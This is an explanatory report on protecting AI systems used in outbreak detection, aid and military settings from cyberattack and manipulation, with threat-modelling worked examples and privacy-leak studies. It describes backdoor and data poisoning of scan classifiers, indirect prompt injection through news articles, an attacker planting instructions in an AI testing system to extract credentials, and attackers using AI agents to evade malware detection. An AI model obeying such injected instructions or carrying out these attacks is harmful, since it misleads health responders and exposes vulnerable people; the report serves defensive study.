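# Protecting AI systems used in pandemic and conflict response from cyberattack and manipulation

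## How AI is used in pandemics and armed conflict, and how it can be attacked

Health agencies, aid organisations and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect outbreaks, read medical scans, forecast need, assess damage and advise commanders. A crisis system is an AI system used to respond to a pandemic or an armed conflict, together with its data and networks. Many crisis systems are simpler than a chatbot. They use a model trained on examples to sort, count or predict, and a person reads the result. Some now also include a language model.

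An attacker can target the computers, accounts and networks that a crisis system runs on, as with any other software, or can exploit the way its model learns from data and processes inputs. Intruders have broken into the computers of hospitals and aid agencies many times. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated attacks on the models themselves in the laboratory, but field cases are much rarer. Neither the break-ins nor the laboratory results are therefore strong evidence of whether, or how often, attackers fool models in real use, such as those that read hospital scans.

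### Uses in a pandemic

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which looks for outbreaks by scanning news, social media and official websites for signs of unusual illness. The European Commission, whose research centre built the core of the system, records that EIOS picked up its first article on the Wuhan pneumonia cluster at 03:14 UTC on 31 December 2019. EIOS (2025) announced the official launch of version 2.0 on 13 October 2025. According to the WHO release reprinted in allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026), more than 125 countries and 30 organisations were using it a year later, and WHO wants every country to be able to detect a new threat within 24 hours by 2030.

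Etien Luc Koua of WHO's African office said in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that responders to the current Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo use EIOS daily, and that 44 of the region's 47 countries have it. Koua credits epidemic intelligence with cutting detection time from seven days to two. Epidemic intelligence also includes phone alerts and routine clinic reporting, so the improvement isn't due to AI alone.

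One scan-reading system, CAD4TB, scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. Its makers adapted the technology to COVID-19 in 2020. For forecasting, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, which combines many teams' predictions of influenza hospital admissions. Current examples of allocation are harder to find. *Harnessing the Potential of AI Against Covid-19 through the Lens of Cybersecurity* (Sharkov, 2021) reports that AI helped hospitals decide who needed ventilators first. In a well-documented case from 2020, Greece used a system called Eva to choose which arriving travellers to test. Eva's choices depended on earlier test results, so a batch of false results could have sent the next day's tests to the wrong people.

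### Uses in armed conflict

The UN refugee agency's Biometric Identity Management System matches fingerprints and iris scans to check who has registered for aid and who has already received it. The World Food Programme and Google Research developed SKAI, which compares satellite images from before and after a disaster to estimate which buildings have been damaged. The same method works for damage from shelling. VIEWS, a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead. It learns from records of past violence that researchers compile largely from news reports, so, like EIOS, it depends on what journalists manage to publish.

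The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. NATO bought a version in 2025. Maven is a decision support system, which analyses data and recommends actions to a person who decides. Drones can operate with less human involvement. Auterion's Skynode, a small onboard computer supplied to Ukraine, lets a drone keep following a target by camera after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

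These systems differ greatly in how much time people have to catch a mistake. An aid planner can spend weeks questioning a VIEWS forecast, but no one has time to question a drone's output in its last few seconds of flight, so any protection must already be in the model or in the rules for launching the drone.

### One report, from collection to action

EIOS collects hundreds of thousands of articles a day from tens of thousands of public sources, according to WHO's *Collaboration*, an undated account of the system's technology. An attacker can manipulate what it collects without breaking into it. Anyone who can publish on a site that EIOS collects from, such as a local news site, can add a false story about unexplained deaths, and anyone who can get a true story taken down before EIOS collects it can keep it out.

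Software then sorts the story. EIOS has done this mainly with lexical rules, word patterns in many languages that assign a text to categories such as a disease, while other components extract places and names. Someone who knows the rules can word a text to trigger or evade them. EIOS also plans a unified category tree for all its user communities, which will make sharing easier but will also allow one mistaken or tampered-with rule to affect many countries at once.

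A trained model learns its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules, so an attacker who can change the examples can also change the model. WHO describes a filter, under development with Germany's Robert Koch Institute, that learns from articles analysts have marked as relevant or irrelevant. A second project would recommend articles based on what users do in the system. If such a tool goes into service, an attacker could use a stolen analyst account to influence what other analysts see.

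AI systems that read medical scans can be sabotaged through their training data. *The Promise of AI in Detection, Diagnosis, and Epidemiology for Combating COVID-19* (Abdulkareem and Petersen, 2021) describes a system that outlines the lungs in a CT scan, then assigns the image to one of four classes: COVID-19, influenza, other pneumonia or no pneumonia. Its developers gathered 10,250 scans from three centres in China and three public databases, trained the system on about half and tested it on the rest. Someone could plant or relabel images in any of these sources. On outside data, the system reached an AUC of 97.77%. AUC measures how well a model separates classes, and guessing scores 50%. This result is reassuring about ordinary errors but much less so about sabotage, because an attacker can train a model to fail only when a particular mark appears, and clean test scans won't contain the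 mark.

In outbreak detection, people review the model's output. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Korea's disease control agency did this between June and October 2023, using the older version of EIOS. The agency's dashboard gathered 99,945 items. Eight trained staff, who also watched other sources, screened them against set criteria and kept 2,844 as signals. They then checked each signal against other sources, including official statements, embassies and the national contact points for international health rules, which left 425 events that might threaten Korea. The agency shared information on 96 of these outside the agency, mostly in weekly public reports and travel health advice. An attacker could still interfere at this last step by taking over the channel that carries the warning.

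Judging by the Korean numbers, hiding an outbreak may be easier than inventing one. An invented outbreak has to pass verification, which about 85% of signals failed. To hide a real one, an attacker only needs to disguise a report so that it falls among the 97% of items that staff set aside at the first screening, which the procedure does not require anyone to check again. The attacker would still have to deal with news arriving by other routes. News of a large outbreak arrives by many routes, but early news from one village may arrive by only one.

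Once a response begins, teams collect more sensitive data. ICT&health reports that in Congo, laboratory results reach a shared case database the same day, and field workers record investigations and lists of patients' contacts on phones and tablets. False laboratory results could misdirect the response, and a lost tablet or stolen password could expose the people listed.

### What attackers damage, and how

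Security specialists sort attacks by whether the victim loses confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Integrity means that nobody has altered data or results without permission. Availability means that users can reach a system when they need it. A data breach, which is unauthorised access to stored data, harms confidentiality. A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users, and a military strike on a data centre can do the same.

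The usual reference for attacks on the models is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), its latest final edition, keeps the same division but uses "privacy" for confidentiality, and it leaves attacks on the underlying computers to traditional cybersecurity. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of AI, but the new name changes nothing for systems such as X-ray classifiers.

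An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. In the textbook version the attacker starts with an input *x*, which the model *f* labels correctly, and looks for an altered input *x*′ such that

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), while the distance between *x* and *x*′ stays below some small limit ε.

The limit keeps the change too small for a person to notice. Attackers in the physical world often ignore it. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a vision model misread a scene, can be in plain view. The stripes on some trucks in Ukraine may be a cruder attempt to fool vision models.

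Data poisoning means planting false or altered data in what a model learns from or consults. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for attacks on training and distinguish several types. Availability poisoning makes a model worse for everyone, while targeted poisoning makes it fail on a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a hidden pattern, which the attacker later adds to an input. This requires some control over both the training data and the inputs the model receives in use. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot change the labels and so plants examples that look correctly labelled, which makes them hard to find by checking labels.

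In a related attack called model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's internal numbers directly. Medical AI can be exposed to this attack through federated learning, a popular answer to the shortage of patient data that Abdulkareem and Petersen recommend. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting updates, so patients' scans stay at the hospital. But a malicious or hacked hospital can send a harmful update. Vassilev and colleagues report that model poisoning is most prevalent in federated learning and in the supply chain, where a supplier, or someone who has hacked the supplier, hands over a model that already contains malicious code.

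In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in a language model's input that the model then follows as an instruction. NIST calls the attack "indirect" when the text arrives in a document or web page rather than being typed by the user. In outbreak detection, a news article could contain a line telling the model to leave a certain town out of its summary. WHO's plans for EIOS include automatic summaries of clusters of articles, which could expose it to this kind of attack. The NIST index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because the damage depends on what the model can read and do.

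Some attackers only want to extract information. In membership inference, they use a model's answers to work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. In data reconstruction, they recover the content of records, and in property inference, they learn something about the training data as a whole, such as how much of it came from one region. In model extraction, they copy information about the model itself. Revealing membership alone can be dangerous. If developers trained a model only on records of people who had fled a certain government, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would reveal to that government that the person had fled.

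Energy-latency attacks target a system's availability and are specific to AI models. Anyone who can submit inputs to the model can send ones that force unusually heavy computation, which slows the service or drains its power.

How much the attacker knows also matters. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals and, in Vassilev and colleagues' definition, its training data. This lets the attacker calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, so they have to try inputs and observe the results, or build an attack on a similar model and hope it works on the target. Gray-box cases fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the model's design but not its trained values. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case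 test.

That ranking holds somewhat less well in war. A soldier who recovers a crashed drone may also obtain the AI model on board, and many organisations build on models that anyone can download. It seems unwise to rely on secrecy to protect any system that flies over enemy territory.

Modern encryption often comes with a formal proof that it is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. A new attack can defeat these defences.

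### What a crisis changes

Sharkov writes that most COVID-19 applications moved quickly from experiment to practical use, and counts this as a success. Abdulkareem and Petersen, writing the same year, found few successful deployments, which they blamed partly on limited data and a lack of outside evaluation. They may have been looking at different tools, since a chatbot is easier to deploy than a diagnostic model. Both accounts raise security concerns, because a tool that skipped outside evaluation has probably skipped attack testing too.

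When a model has little training data, each planted example can influence it more. The CT collection described above was large for its time, yet only 132 of its 10,250 scans showed influenza. Adding 13 false influenza scans would have made up about 9% of that class but only about 0.1% of the collection. Whether so few would change the model's behaviour depends on the model and on how well the attacker chose them, but a check of overall data quality could easily miss them. Other models were trained on far less data. Abdulkareem and Petersen mention a blood-test classifier built from 169 patients that scored about 97% but was never used in frontline care.

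Sharkov, citing the consultancy Gartner, says that organisations found many of their models irrelevant once COVID-19 arrived, because the historical data behind them no longer reflected current conditions. Such changes are a particular problem for defenders, who often detect attacks by looking for unusual activity. In a crisis, legitimate activity can look unusual too. According to WHO, EIOS took in ten times its usual volume early in the pandemic. A hostile flood of false reports at that time would have been hard to distinguish from real news.

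Staff run short at the same time. In an ordinary year, the Korean dashboard produced about 650 items a day for eight people, or roughly 80 each. If volume there had risen tenfold, each would have faced about 800. The natural response is to let software discard more items, but this automates decisions that people used to make and gives attackers more reason to target the filter. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) supports using AI to pull scattered outbreak reports together faster than manual review can, provided that people oversee it. Someone with 800 articles to read can provide little useful oversight.

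The areas that most need help often have the weakest networks. EIOS is adding radio transcription partly because many vulnerable areas have little internet. Field workers' devices may go days without a connection, during which they miss security updates and managers cannot remotely lock a stolen one. Designers can store more data on each device so that work continues offline, but then more data is lost when a device goes missing.

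Cyberattacks continue during crises. Sharkov reports more than 445 million cyberattacks in 2020, double the year before, and a fourfold rise in complaints to the FBI. The first figure depends heavily on what counts as an attack, and both concern the ordinary computer systems that crisis systems run on, not AI models in particular.

Aid and health agencies hold information that many people would not have given freely, about people whom an armed group might want to find. A refugee may agree to an iris scan for fear of losing a food ration, and an Ebola patient's contacts are put on a list because someone else fell ill. After the 2022 breach of Red Cross data on missing and displaced people, nobody could simply give the victims new identities. A stolen iris scan is worse than a stolen password for the same reason, because the person cannot change it.

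## Deciding which threats to deal with first

Few health agencies or aid organisations have the resources to defend against every kind of attack at once. To choose which to address, security engineers write a threat model, a description of who might attack and what those attackers want, know and can do. Shostack and Dykstra (2024) describe threat modelling in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* as a way to understand a system and what can go wrong with it. They argue that it helps even with disasters that happen once in several decades.

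### Writing a threat model

A hypothetical outbreak-alert service for one region collects local news stories and reports from clinics, some of which send photographs of their paper registers for software to read. A model scores each report, and two analysts check those with high scores. The service texts district health officers when the analysts confirm an outbreak.

The operator first lists the assets, meaning whatever an attacker could damage or steal. Here they include patients' names, the model and its training data, the alert channel, and health officers' trust in the alerts. Then the operator considers possible attackers one at a time. A cattle trader, for example, might want to keep an anthrax outbreak quiet until after market day. The trader knows that the service reads the local news site and could interfere without a password, because the site's owner would take down a story for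 a small payment. People would then buy infected meat for another week.

A ransomware gang, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them, needs a separate entry. It knows nothing about outbreaks, gets in through an unpatched server or a stolen password, and stops all alerts until the operator rebuilds the service. Of these two threats, prompt patching would help only against the gang, and asking clinics to report suspected anthrax directly would help only against the trader.

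The operator should also write down the model's assumptions. Shostack and Dykstra recall that pandemic planners expected contagious people to have symptoms such as fever, which airport checks could catch, but COVID-19 proved them wrong. Similarly, the alert service might treat two news sites reporting the same deaths as independent sources when one has copied the other.

### Who attacks, and what they want

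Criminal groups want money. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, 99% of health care breaches had a financial motive and 2% involved espionage (some had both). A victim's mission rarely deters these groups. In a story Mastercard retells from the CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva charity that helps aid groups with security, an aid worker told a ransom negotiator that the attack was keeping children from treatment, and the negotiator offered a discount for NGOs. Such gangs have no reason to care whether a model's answers are right, so they will usually lock the system or steal the data rather than tamper with the model.

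States want information about people, plans and technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose activity was consistent with Russian state espionage and who used the company's Claude models against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. Anthropic does not report that anyone used the results to fool a drone, but studying stolen software in this way is how an attacker moves from black-box towards white-box knowledge.

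Aid groups are targets too. *What Makes Cybersecurity in Humanitarian Aid Different?* cites Microsoft figures that rank NGOs fourth among the sectors most targeted by state-linked attackers in 2024 and 2025. SentinelLABS's *PhantomCaptcha* describes a one-day campaign against staff of the Red Cross, UNICEF and the Norwegian Refugee Council who worked on relief in Ukraine. The attackers posed as the Ukrainian President's Office and tried to get staff to install software that would let the attackers control their computers remotely. The campaign ran through Russian-owned servers, which suggests Russian involvement but doesn't establish who sent the emails.

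A threat model that lists only intruders leaves out governments that may be able to get data without hacking. In *Cybersecurity threats, challenges, and strategies in humanitarian operations*, a review of 34 sources, Anfuso, Bartolucci and colleagues (2026) point out that host and donor governments can demand refugees' biometric data to compare with national databases.

Parties to a local conflict often want to find particular people. Anfuso and colleagues cite a warning that medical records can reveal whether a high-profile target has received treatment or is in detention, and that armed groups may ask aid workers to surrender their phones during meetings. False stories can also serve a party's aims, as when campaigns in Syria portrayed the White Helmets, a rescue group, as affiliates of al-Qaeda. There is less evidence on local armed groups than on criminals. Only 11 of the 34 sources were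 empirical studies, and the review did not grade their quality.

Insiders already have access, and Verizon attributes 19% of health care breaches to them, compared with 5% in manufacturing. That count includes people who make mistakes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the most common errors in Verizon's health care data were sending information to the wrong person, losing unencrypted devices and leaving databases open to the internet. A threat model can reasonably include a resentful analyst who relabels training data, but an analyst is much more likely to email a patient list to the wrong address by mistake.

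These categories overlap. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, writes in Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* that China, Iran, North Korea and Russia directly or indirectly support the gangs that attack US hospitals. When an operator is deciding what to fix, the attacker's aim and access usually matter more than whether a government tolerates the attacker.

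### How often attackers strike health and aid bodies

The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US health care in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). The total of 642 was the highest of any sector, ahead of financial services with 447. The 2024 figures were 238 and 206 (AHA, 2025), so reported ransomware attacks nearly doubled while reported breaches fell slightly. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives only 278 ransomware attacks for 2025, probably by mistake. That number is exactly 460 minus the 182 breaches, and it would put health care behind critical manufacturing, which had 355, although TechTarget ranks health care first.

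A sector's rank depends on whose data is used. Verizon confirmed 1,438 health care breaches over roughly the same period, about eight times the FBI's number, yet health care ranked only fourth in its data. Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries, and US health care organisations have to report many breaches that other businesses would not have to disclose. The number of people affected is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. Hackers took the records of 259 million Americans in 2024, but a single attack on the payments company Change Healthcare accounted for 190 million of them.

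The figures for aid organisations are patchier. NetHope's *2025 State of Humanitarian and Development Cybersecurity Report* surveyed 30 large non-profits and found that 40% reported no incidents, up from 29% the year before. The difference is about three organisations, so it is weak evidence of progress.

Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from hostile traffic, counted 38.5 billion malicious requests against the civil society groups it protects between February 2025 and January 2026. Denial-of-service attacks made up 81.7% of them. A single attack can produce billions of requests. One on Wahana Visi Indonesia, a Christian aid organisation, produced 4.9 billion in three days, about an eighth of the total. Another, on Britain's Refugee Council, lasted more than seven days but produced only 261 million. An operator estimating how long a website might be down will learn more from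 the duration of attacks than from request counts.

None of these figures gives the chance that a particular organisation will be attacked in a given year, but surveys come closer. Anfuso and colleagues cite one in which 26 of 53 non-profit respondents had experienced ransomware. Assuming the risk was the same every year, the yearly chance would be about 13% if the answers covered the previous five years, or about 7% if they covered ten. These estimates may be too high, because organisations that have been attacked may be more likely to answer such a survey.

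### Attackers' own use of AI

Criminals were already using AI to run attacks in 2025. HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* describes an extortion campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account out of 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent and skill, 35 for how much the model could help and 30 for the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the sample includes only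 accounts that left enough detail to analyse. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28).

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first case the group had found of attackers holding a zero-day exploit that they had probably developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals planned to use theirs on many victims at once. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but still required a valid password, so protecting passwords would have blocked it.

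By the summer, AI agents were doing much of the work in the attacks that Anthropic described. The Russian-linked group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until they didn't. A Chinese-speaking group whose roughly fifty targets included health care had agents search for new software flaws around the clock. One data thief used a single stolen developer credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models, so the cases are better evidence of what attackers can now do than of how often they do it.

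Most AI-assisted malware still uses familiar methods. Verizon found that fewer than 2.5% of its observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Some of Verizon's AI results come from Anthropic's data, so the two companies' findings are not fully independent. Together, the findings suggest that operators need the same defences as before but have to apply them faster. The findings also make it unwise to exclude an attack from a threat model on the grounds that the likely attacker lacks the skill, because AI can now help that attacker.

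### A worked ranking

The simplest way to rank threats is to multiply the chance of each one in a year by the damage it would do:

expected days lost = chance in a year × days lost if it happens

The table applies this to the outbreak-alert service, using invented numbers. A lost day is one on which health officers cannot rely on the service because it is down or its alerts are wrong.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Days lost if it happens | Expected days lost a year |
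|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 10% | 14 | 1.4 |
| False reports | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Crafted image that the register-reading software misreads | 1% | 5 | 0.05 |

Ransomware comes first, although false reports are three times as likely. But if the health officers ignored the service for a week after a false alarm, each false report would lose 7 days instead of 2. The expected loss from false reports would then rise to 2.1 days, which would put them first. They overtake ransomware when each one loses about 4.7 days. The operator therefore only needs to judge whether a false alarm loses more or less than five days, and can ask the health officers how they reacted to the last one.

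The crafted image is much less sensitive to such changes. At a 1% chance, it would have to cost 140 days to match ransomware.

After ranking the threats, planners still have to compare how much each defence would save and its price. Suppose that better backups would cut a ransomware outage from 14 days to 4, saving 1 expected day a year, while a second check on incoming reports would halve the chance of a false alarm. If each false alarm wastes 2 days, the check saves only 0.3 expected days a year, but if each wastes 7, it saves 1.05, slightly more than the backups. In the 7-day case, the check should come first if it is also cheaper.

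Ranking threats by days of lost service has two limits. The theft of a list of Ebola patients' contacts might not interrupt the service and still get someone killed, so the operator needs a separate ranking for harm to people. The method also treats one 14-day outage as equal to fourteen one-day outages. In the first weeks of an epidemic, the long outage is far worse because an outbreak can spread a long way in two weeks without an alert.

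### The dispute over priorities

Many security specialists would fix ordinary weaknesses first, because these account for most of the recorded harm. Verizon found that attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 31% of breaches across all sectors, more than by any other route. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already under attack, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days. An aid agency that takes six weeks to install a patch has little reason to start by defending against images crafted to fool its AI.

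Others answer that the records are biased. A ransomware gang reveals itself to demand payment, but someone who gets a model to overlook a village has good reason to hide it. The CyberPeace Institute found that only one in four NGOs monitors its networks, and a manipulated model is harder to notice than an intruder. DARPA, the US defence research agency, regards the risks to AI on the battlefield as largely unknown.

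To test this objection with the invented numbers, suppose the 1% chance of a crafted image came from recorded cases, and operators notice only one such attack in ten. The true chance would be 10% and the expected loss 0.5 days, still well below ransomware. But an attack that nobody notices also lasts longer. If the software misread registers for 30 days before anyone caught it, the expected loss would be 3 days, more than twice that of ransomware. Missing records alone probably don't justify putting model attacks first, but they could if failures also go undetected for a long time.

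Recent cases also make the two sides harder to separate. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the credentials it held. The attacker tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. This was a real-world attack on an AI system, but the aim was ordinary theft, and limiting which credentials the system held would have reduced the damage.

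Ordinary security also protects models from attackers who need a login, but not from false stories on public news sites. The alert service should therefore start with patches, passwords and backups, while an analyst rechecks a small random sample of the reports that the model scored low. If the analyst keeps finding real outbreaks in the sample, the operator has a reason to give attacks on the model higher priority, or at least to find out why the model is missing the outbreaks.

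## Protecting the personal data of people in crises

Days of lost service are a poor measure of data theft, because intruders can steal data without interrupting a service. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found that intruders had been inside its servers for ten weeks, during which none of its services had stopped.

### The Red Cross breach

The attacked servers held records for Restoring Family Links, a service that looks for people whom war, disaster or migration has separated from their families. ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022) reports that the attack affected more than 515,000 people, including missing people, their relatives and people in detention. Their data came from at least 60 national societies. The records included names, locations and contact details, which is most of what a persecutor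 would need to find someone.

According to ICRC (2022), the intruders got in on 9 November 2021 through a known flaw in login software that ICRC had not yet patched. The US cybersecurity agency had issued an alert about the flaw in September, according to The Soufan Center's *Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data* (2022), so ICRC had at least 40 days' warning. That delay is close to the median in Verizon's data.

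Once inside, the intruders posed as legitimate users and administrators. Encryption did not stop them, because a system decrypts data for anyone it accepts as an authorised user. They had written some of their code to run only on these servers. ICRC's anti-malware software caught some of their files, but they had designed most of them to get past it. A security company working for ICRC noticed something wrong after ICRC installed endpoint detection software, which watches for suspicious behaviour on each machine, as part of a planned upgrade.

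On 18 January, 70 days after the break-in, ICRC confirmed that the intruders had had access to the data. ICRC noted that breaches took 212 days to identify on average, but 70 days is ample time to copy half a million records, and ICRC presumes the intruders did so. In June 2022 it knew of no publication or sale of the data. Nobody had asked for a ransom, and ICRC could not tell who was responsible. The Soufan Center suspected a state or a state-sponsored group because the attack was so complex and closely targeted, which is plausible but unproven.

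ICRC took the compromised servers offline. ICRC's *Towards safer digital services* (2023) reports that this shut down the website where families start a search, a site that helps migrants and their relatives reconnect, the network's intranet, and case management systems for national societies. Staff could not open the files of the people they were helping. Until then, the network had reunited an average of 12 missing people a day with their families. In *ICRC cyber-attack*, an open letter published a month after the discovery, ICRC's director-general, Robert Mardini, wrote that tracing continued at a minimal level with tools as basic as spreadsheets.

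ICRC relaunched the systems only after it had added two-factor authentication and better threat detection, and after outside testers had tried and failed to break in. The damage was limited because ICRC had already divided its network into segments, which kept the intruders off other servers, and because the intruders deleted nothing, so staff could resume work from the original records.

Staff then had to tell the people affected about the breach, some of whom were migrants with no fixed address. Staff assessed each person's risk and used phone calls, letters, hotlines and visits to remote communities. The ICRC also explained it in a picture leaflet, which warned people to ignore suspicious calls asking for information or money. Most people they reached wanted the search for their relatives to continue, though people looking for missing relatives have few other places to ask.

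The intruders broke into a database, not an AI model, and ICRC's accounts of the breach don't mention a model. The case still matters for AI because an agency that wanted a model to match missing people with hospital or camp records would train it on files like these. Each training copy would be another database to guard, quite possibly on a research server that security staff watch less closely. An intruder posing as an administrator might also alter records, and a few altered records are harder to notice than deleted ones. ICRC could cut off the intruders by unplugging its servers, but an agency could not easily take back a trained model it had already given to 60 national societies.

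### Stolen vaccine documents

On 9 December 2020, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, announced that it was investigating a cyberattack. It was reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines at the time. EMA later said that the breach was limited to one IT application and that the intruders mainly sought data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines, including documents belonging to other organisations. According to BioPharm International's *EMA Launches Investigation into Cyberattack* (2020), BioNTech, which developed one of the vaccines with Pfizer, said that neither company's systems had been breached and that it did not know of any trial participants whom the intruders had identified.

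The known harm to individuals was therefore small, but some of the documents then appeared online, including internal emails from November about how EMA was evaluating the vaccines. The thieves had altered some of them before publication, and EMA warned that the changes could undermine trust in vaccines. The alterations turned a breach of confidentiality into an attack on integrity. The altered documents were persuasive because EMA had confirmed the theft.

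EMA responded by pointing to its published scientific assessments. It could hardly release every original email for comparison without making more confidential material public. Digital signatures would partly solve this problem. A leaked email with a valid signature is unaltered, so journalists would have a reason to distrust one without. EMA kept working throughout, and the EU authorised two vaccines around the turn of the year.

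### Finding out who was in the training data

A trained model can leak information about its training data even if nobody breaks into the database. Membership inference attacks reveal whose records were in that data. They work because models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker who already has someone's X-ray submits it to the model and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models.

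Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured this risk patient by patient in seven health datasets, including scans, heart traces and emergency records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had learned from any given record and 100 had not. They then calculated how easily an attacker could tell the two groups apart:

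θ = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the confidence scores from models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀² are the mean and variance for models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. θ is an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If training on a record raises its score by 2 on average, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 1, then θ is Φ(2/√2), or about 0.92.

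Averaged over whole datasets, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom it worked almost perfectly. On a set of skin images, it reached an AUC of at least 0.95 for no patients when the model was small and for one in ten when the model was much larger.

Patients from small groups were often the most exposed. Among the most vulnerable emergency records, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common as in the data overall. Among the most vulnerable mammograms, those with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common. The first patients in an outbreak, or the few members of a minority in a refugee camp, could be exposed in the same way.

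Crisis models often learn from little data, which makes matters worse. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital cohorts tend to memorise more. But developers can reduce the leak cheaply. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took an existing chest X-ray model and trained two kinds of small classifier on top of it:

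| Classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Patients with attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| Small neural network, 30 passes through the data | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The neural network leaked far more and diagnosed no better. In a single run, cutting its training to five passes brought the attack AUC down to 0.694 as well, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. With another X-ray model and dataset, however, shorter training lowered diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. Removing most of the easily readable information about age, race and sex made no difference to the leak.

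Some researchers think the threat of membership inference is overstated. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that an inference must be unequivocal to threaten privacy, that membership inference rarely is, and that developers who defend against it may sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model trained on health records and found no statistically significant difference between members and non-members of the training data.

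An attacker can be more certain that a flagged person was in the training data when a larger share of the people tested were in it. The attack on Askari and Golnari's leakier classifier caught 12.4% of members at a setting that wrongly flagged one non-member in a thousand. If someone tests 100,000 records, of which 1,000 were in the training data, the attack flags 124 members and 99 non-members, so almost half its hits are wrong. If they test 10,000 records and half were in the training data, it flags 620 members and only 5 non-members. An armed group that checks the people of one district against a model trained at the district's only clinic is much closer to the second case.

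The critics' argument is therefore strong for a general hospital dataset but weak for a narrow one in which a person's inclusion is what must be kept secret. The attacker still needs information about the person, but Knolle and colleagues found that some emergency patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basics such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

### When a model repeats its records

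Language models can reveal the contents of a record as well as its presence in the training data. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained an openly available model on 378,000 notes on about 27,000 patients of US family doctors. They then prompted it to write notes about particular patients, varying how much information about the patient the prompt included.

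When given only public facts such as age, sex and occupation, the model revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and clinic, all of which might be on an appointment reminder, 95.9% of the outputs contained passages copied from that patient's notes. The AUC was 0.91 for revealing an abortion and 0.82 for HIV. To check that the model wasn't just inferring diagnoses from the prompt, the researchers compared these patients with similar ones whose notes were not in the training data. The average AUC across six diagnoses was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data.

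The setting was close to a worst case because the notes still contained names, every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model hadn't received the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. About 36% of the copied text was standard template wording. Still, a violent partner who finds an appointment card would have all five details, so an aid agency shouldn't train a language model on named case notes.

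### What shared updates give away

In federated learning, hospitals keep their records and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. But each update is calculated from records, and someone who obtains it can sometimes use it to reconstruct them.
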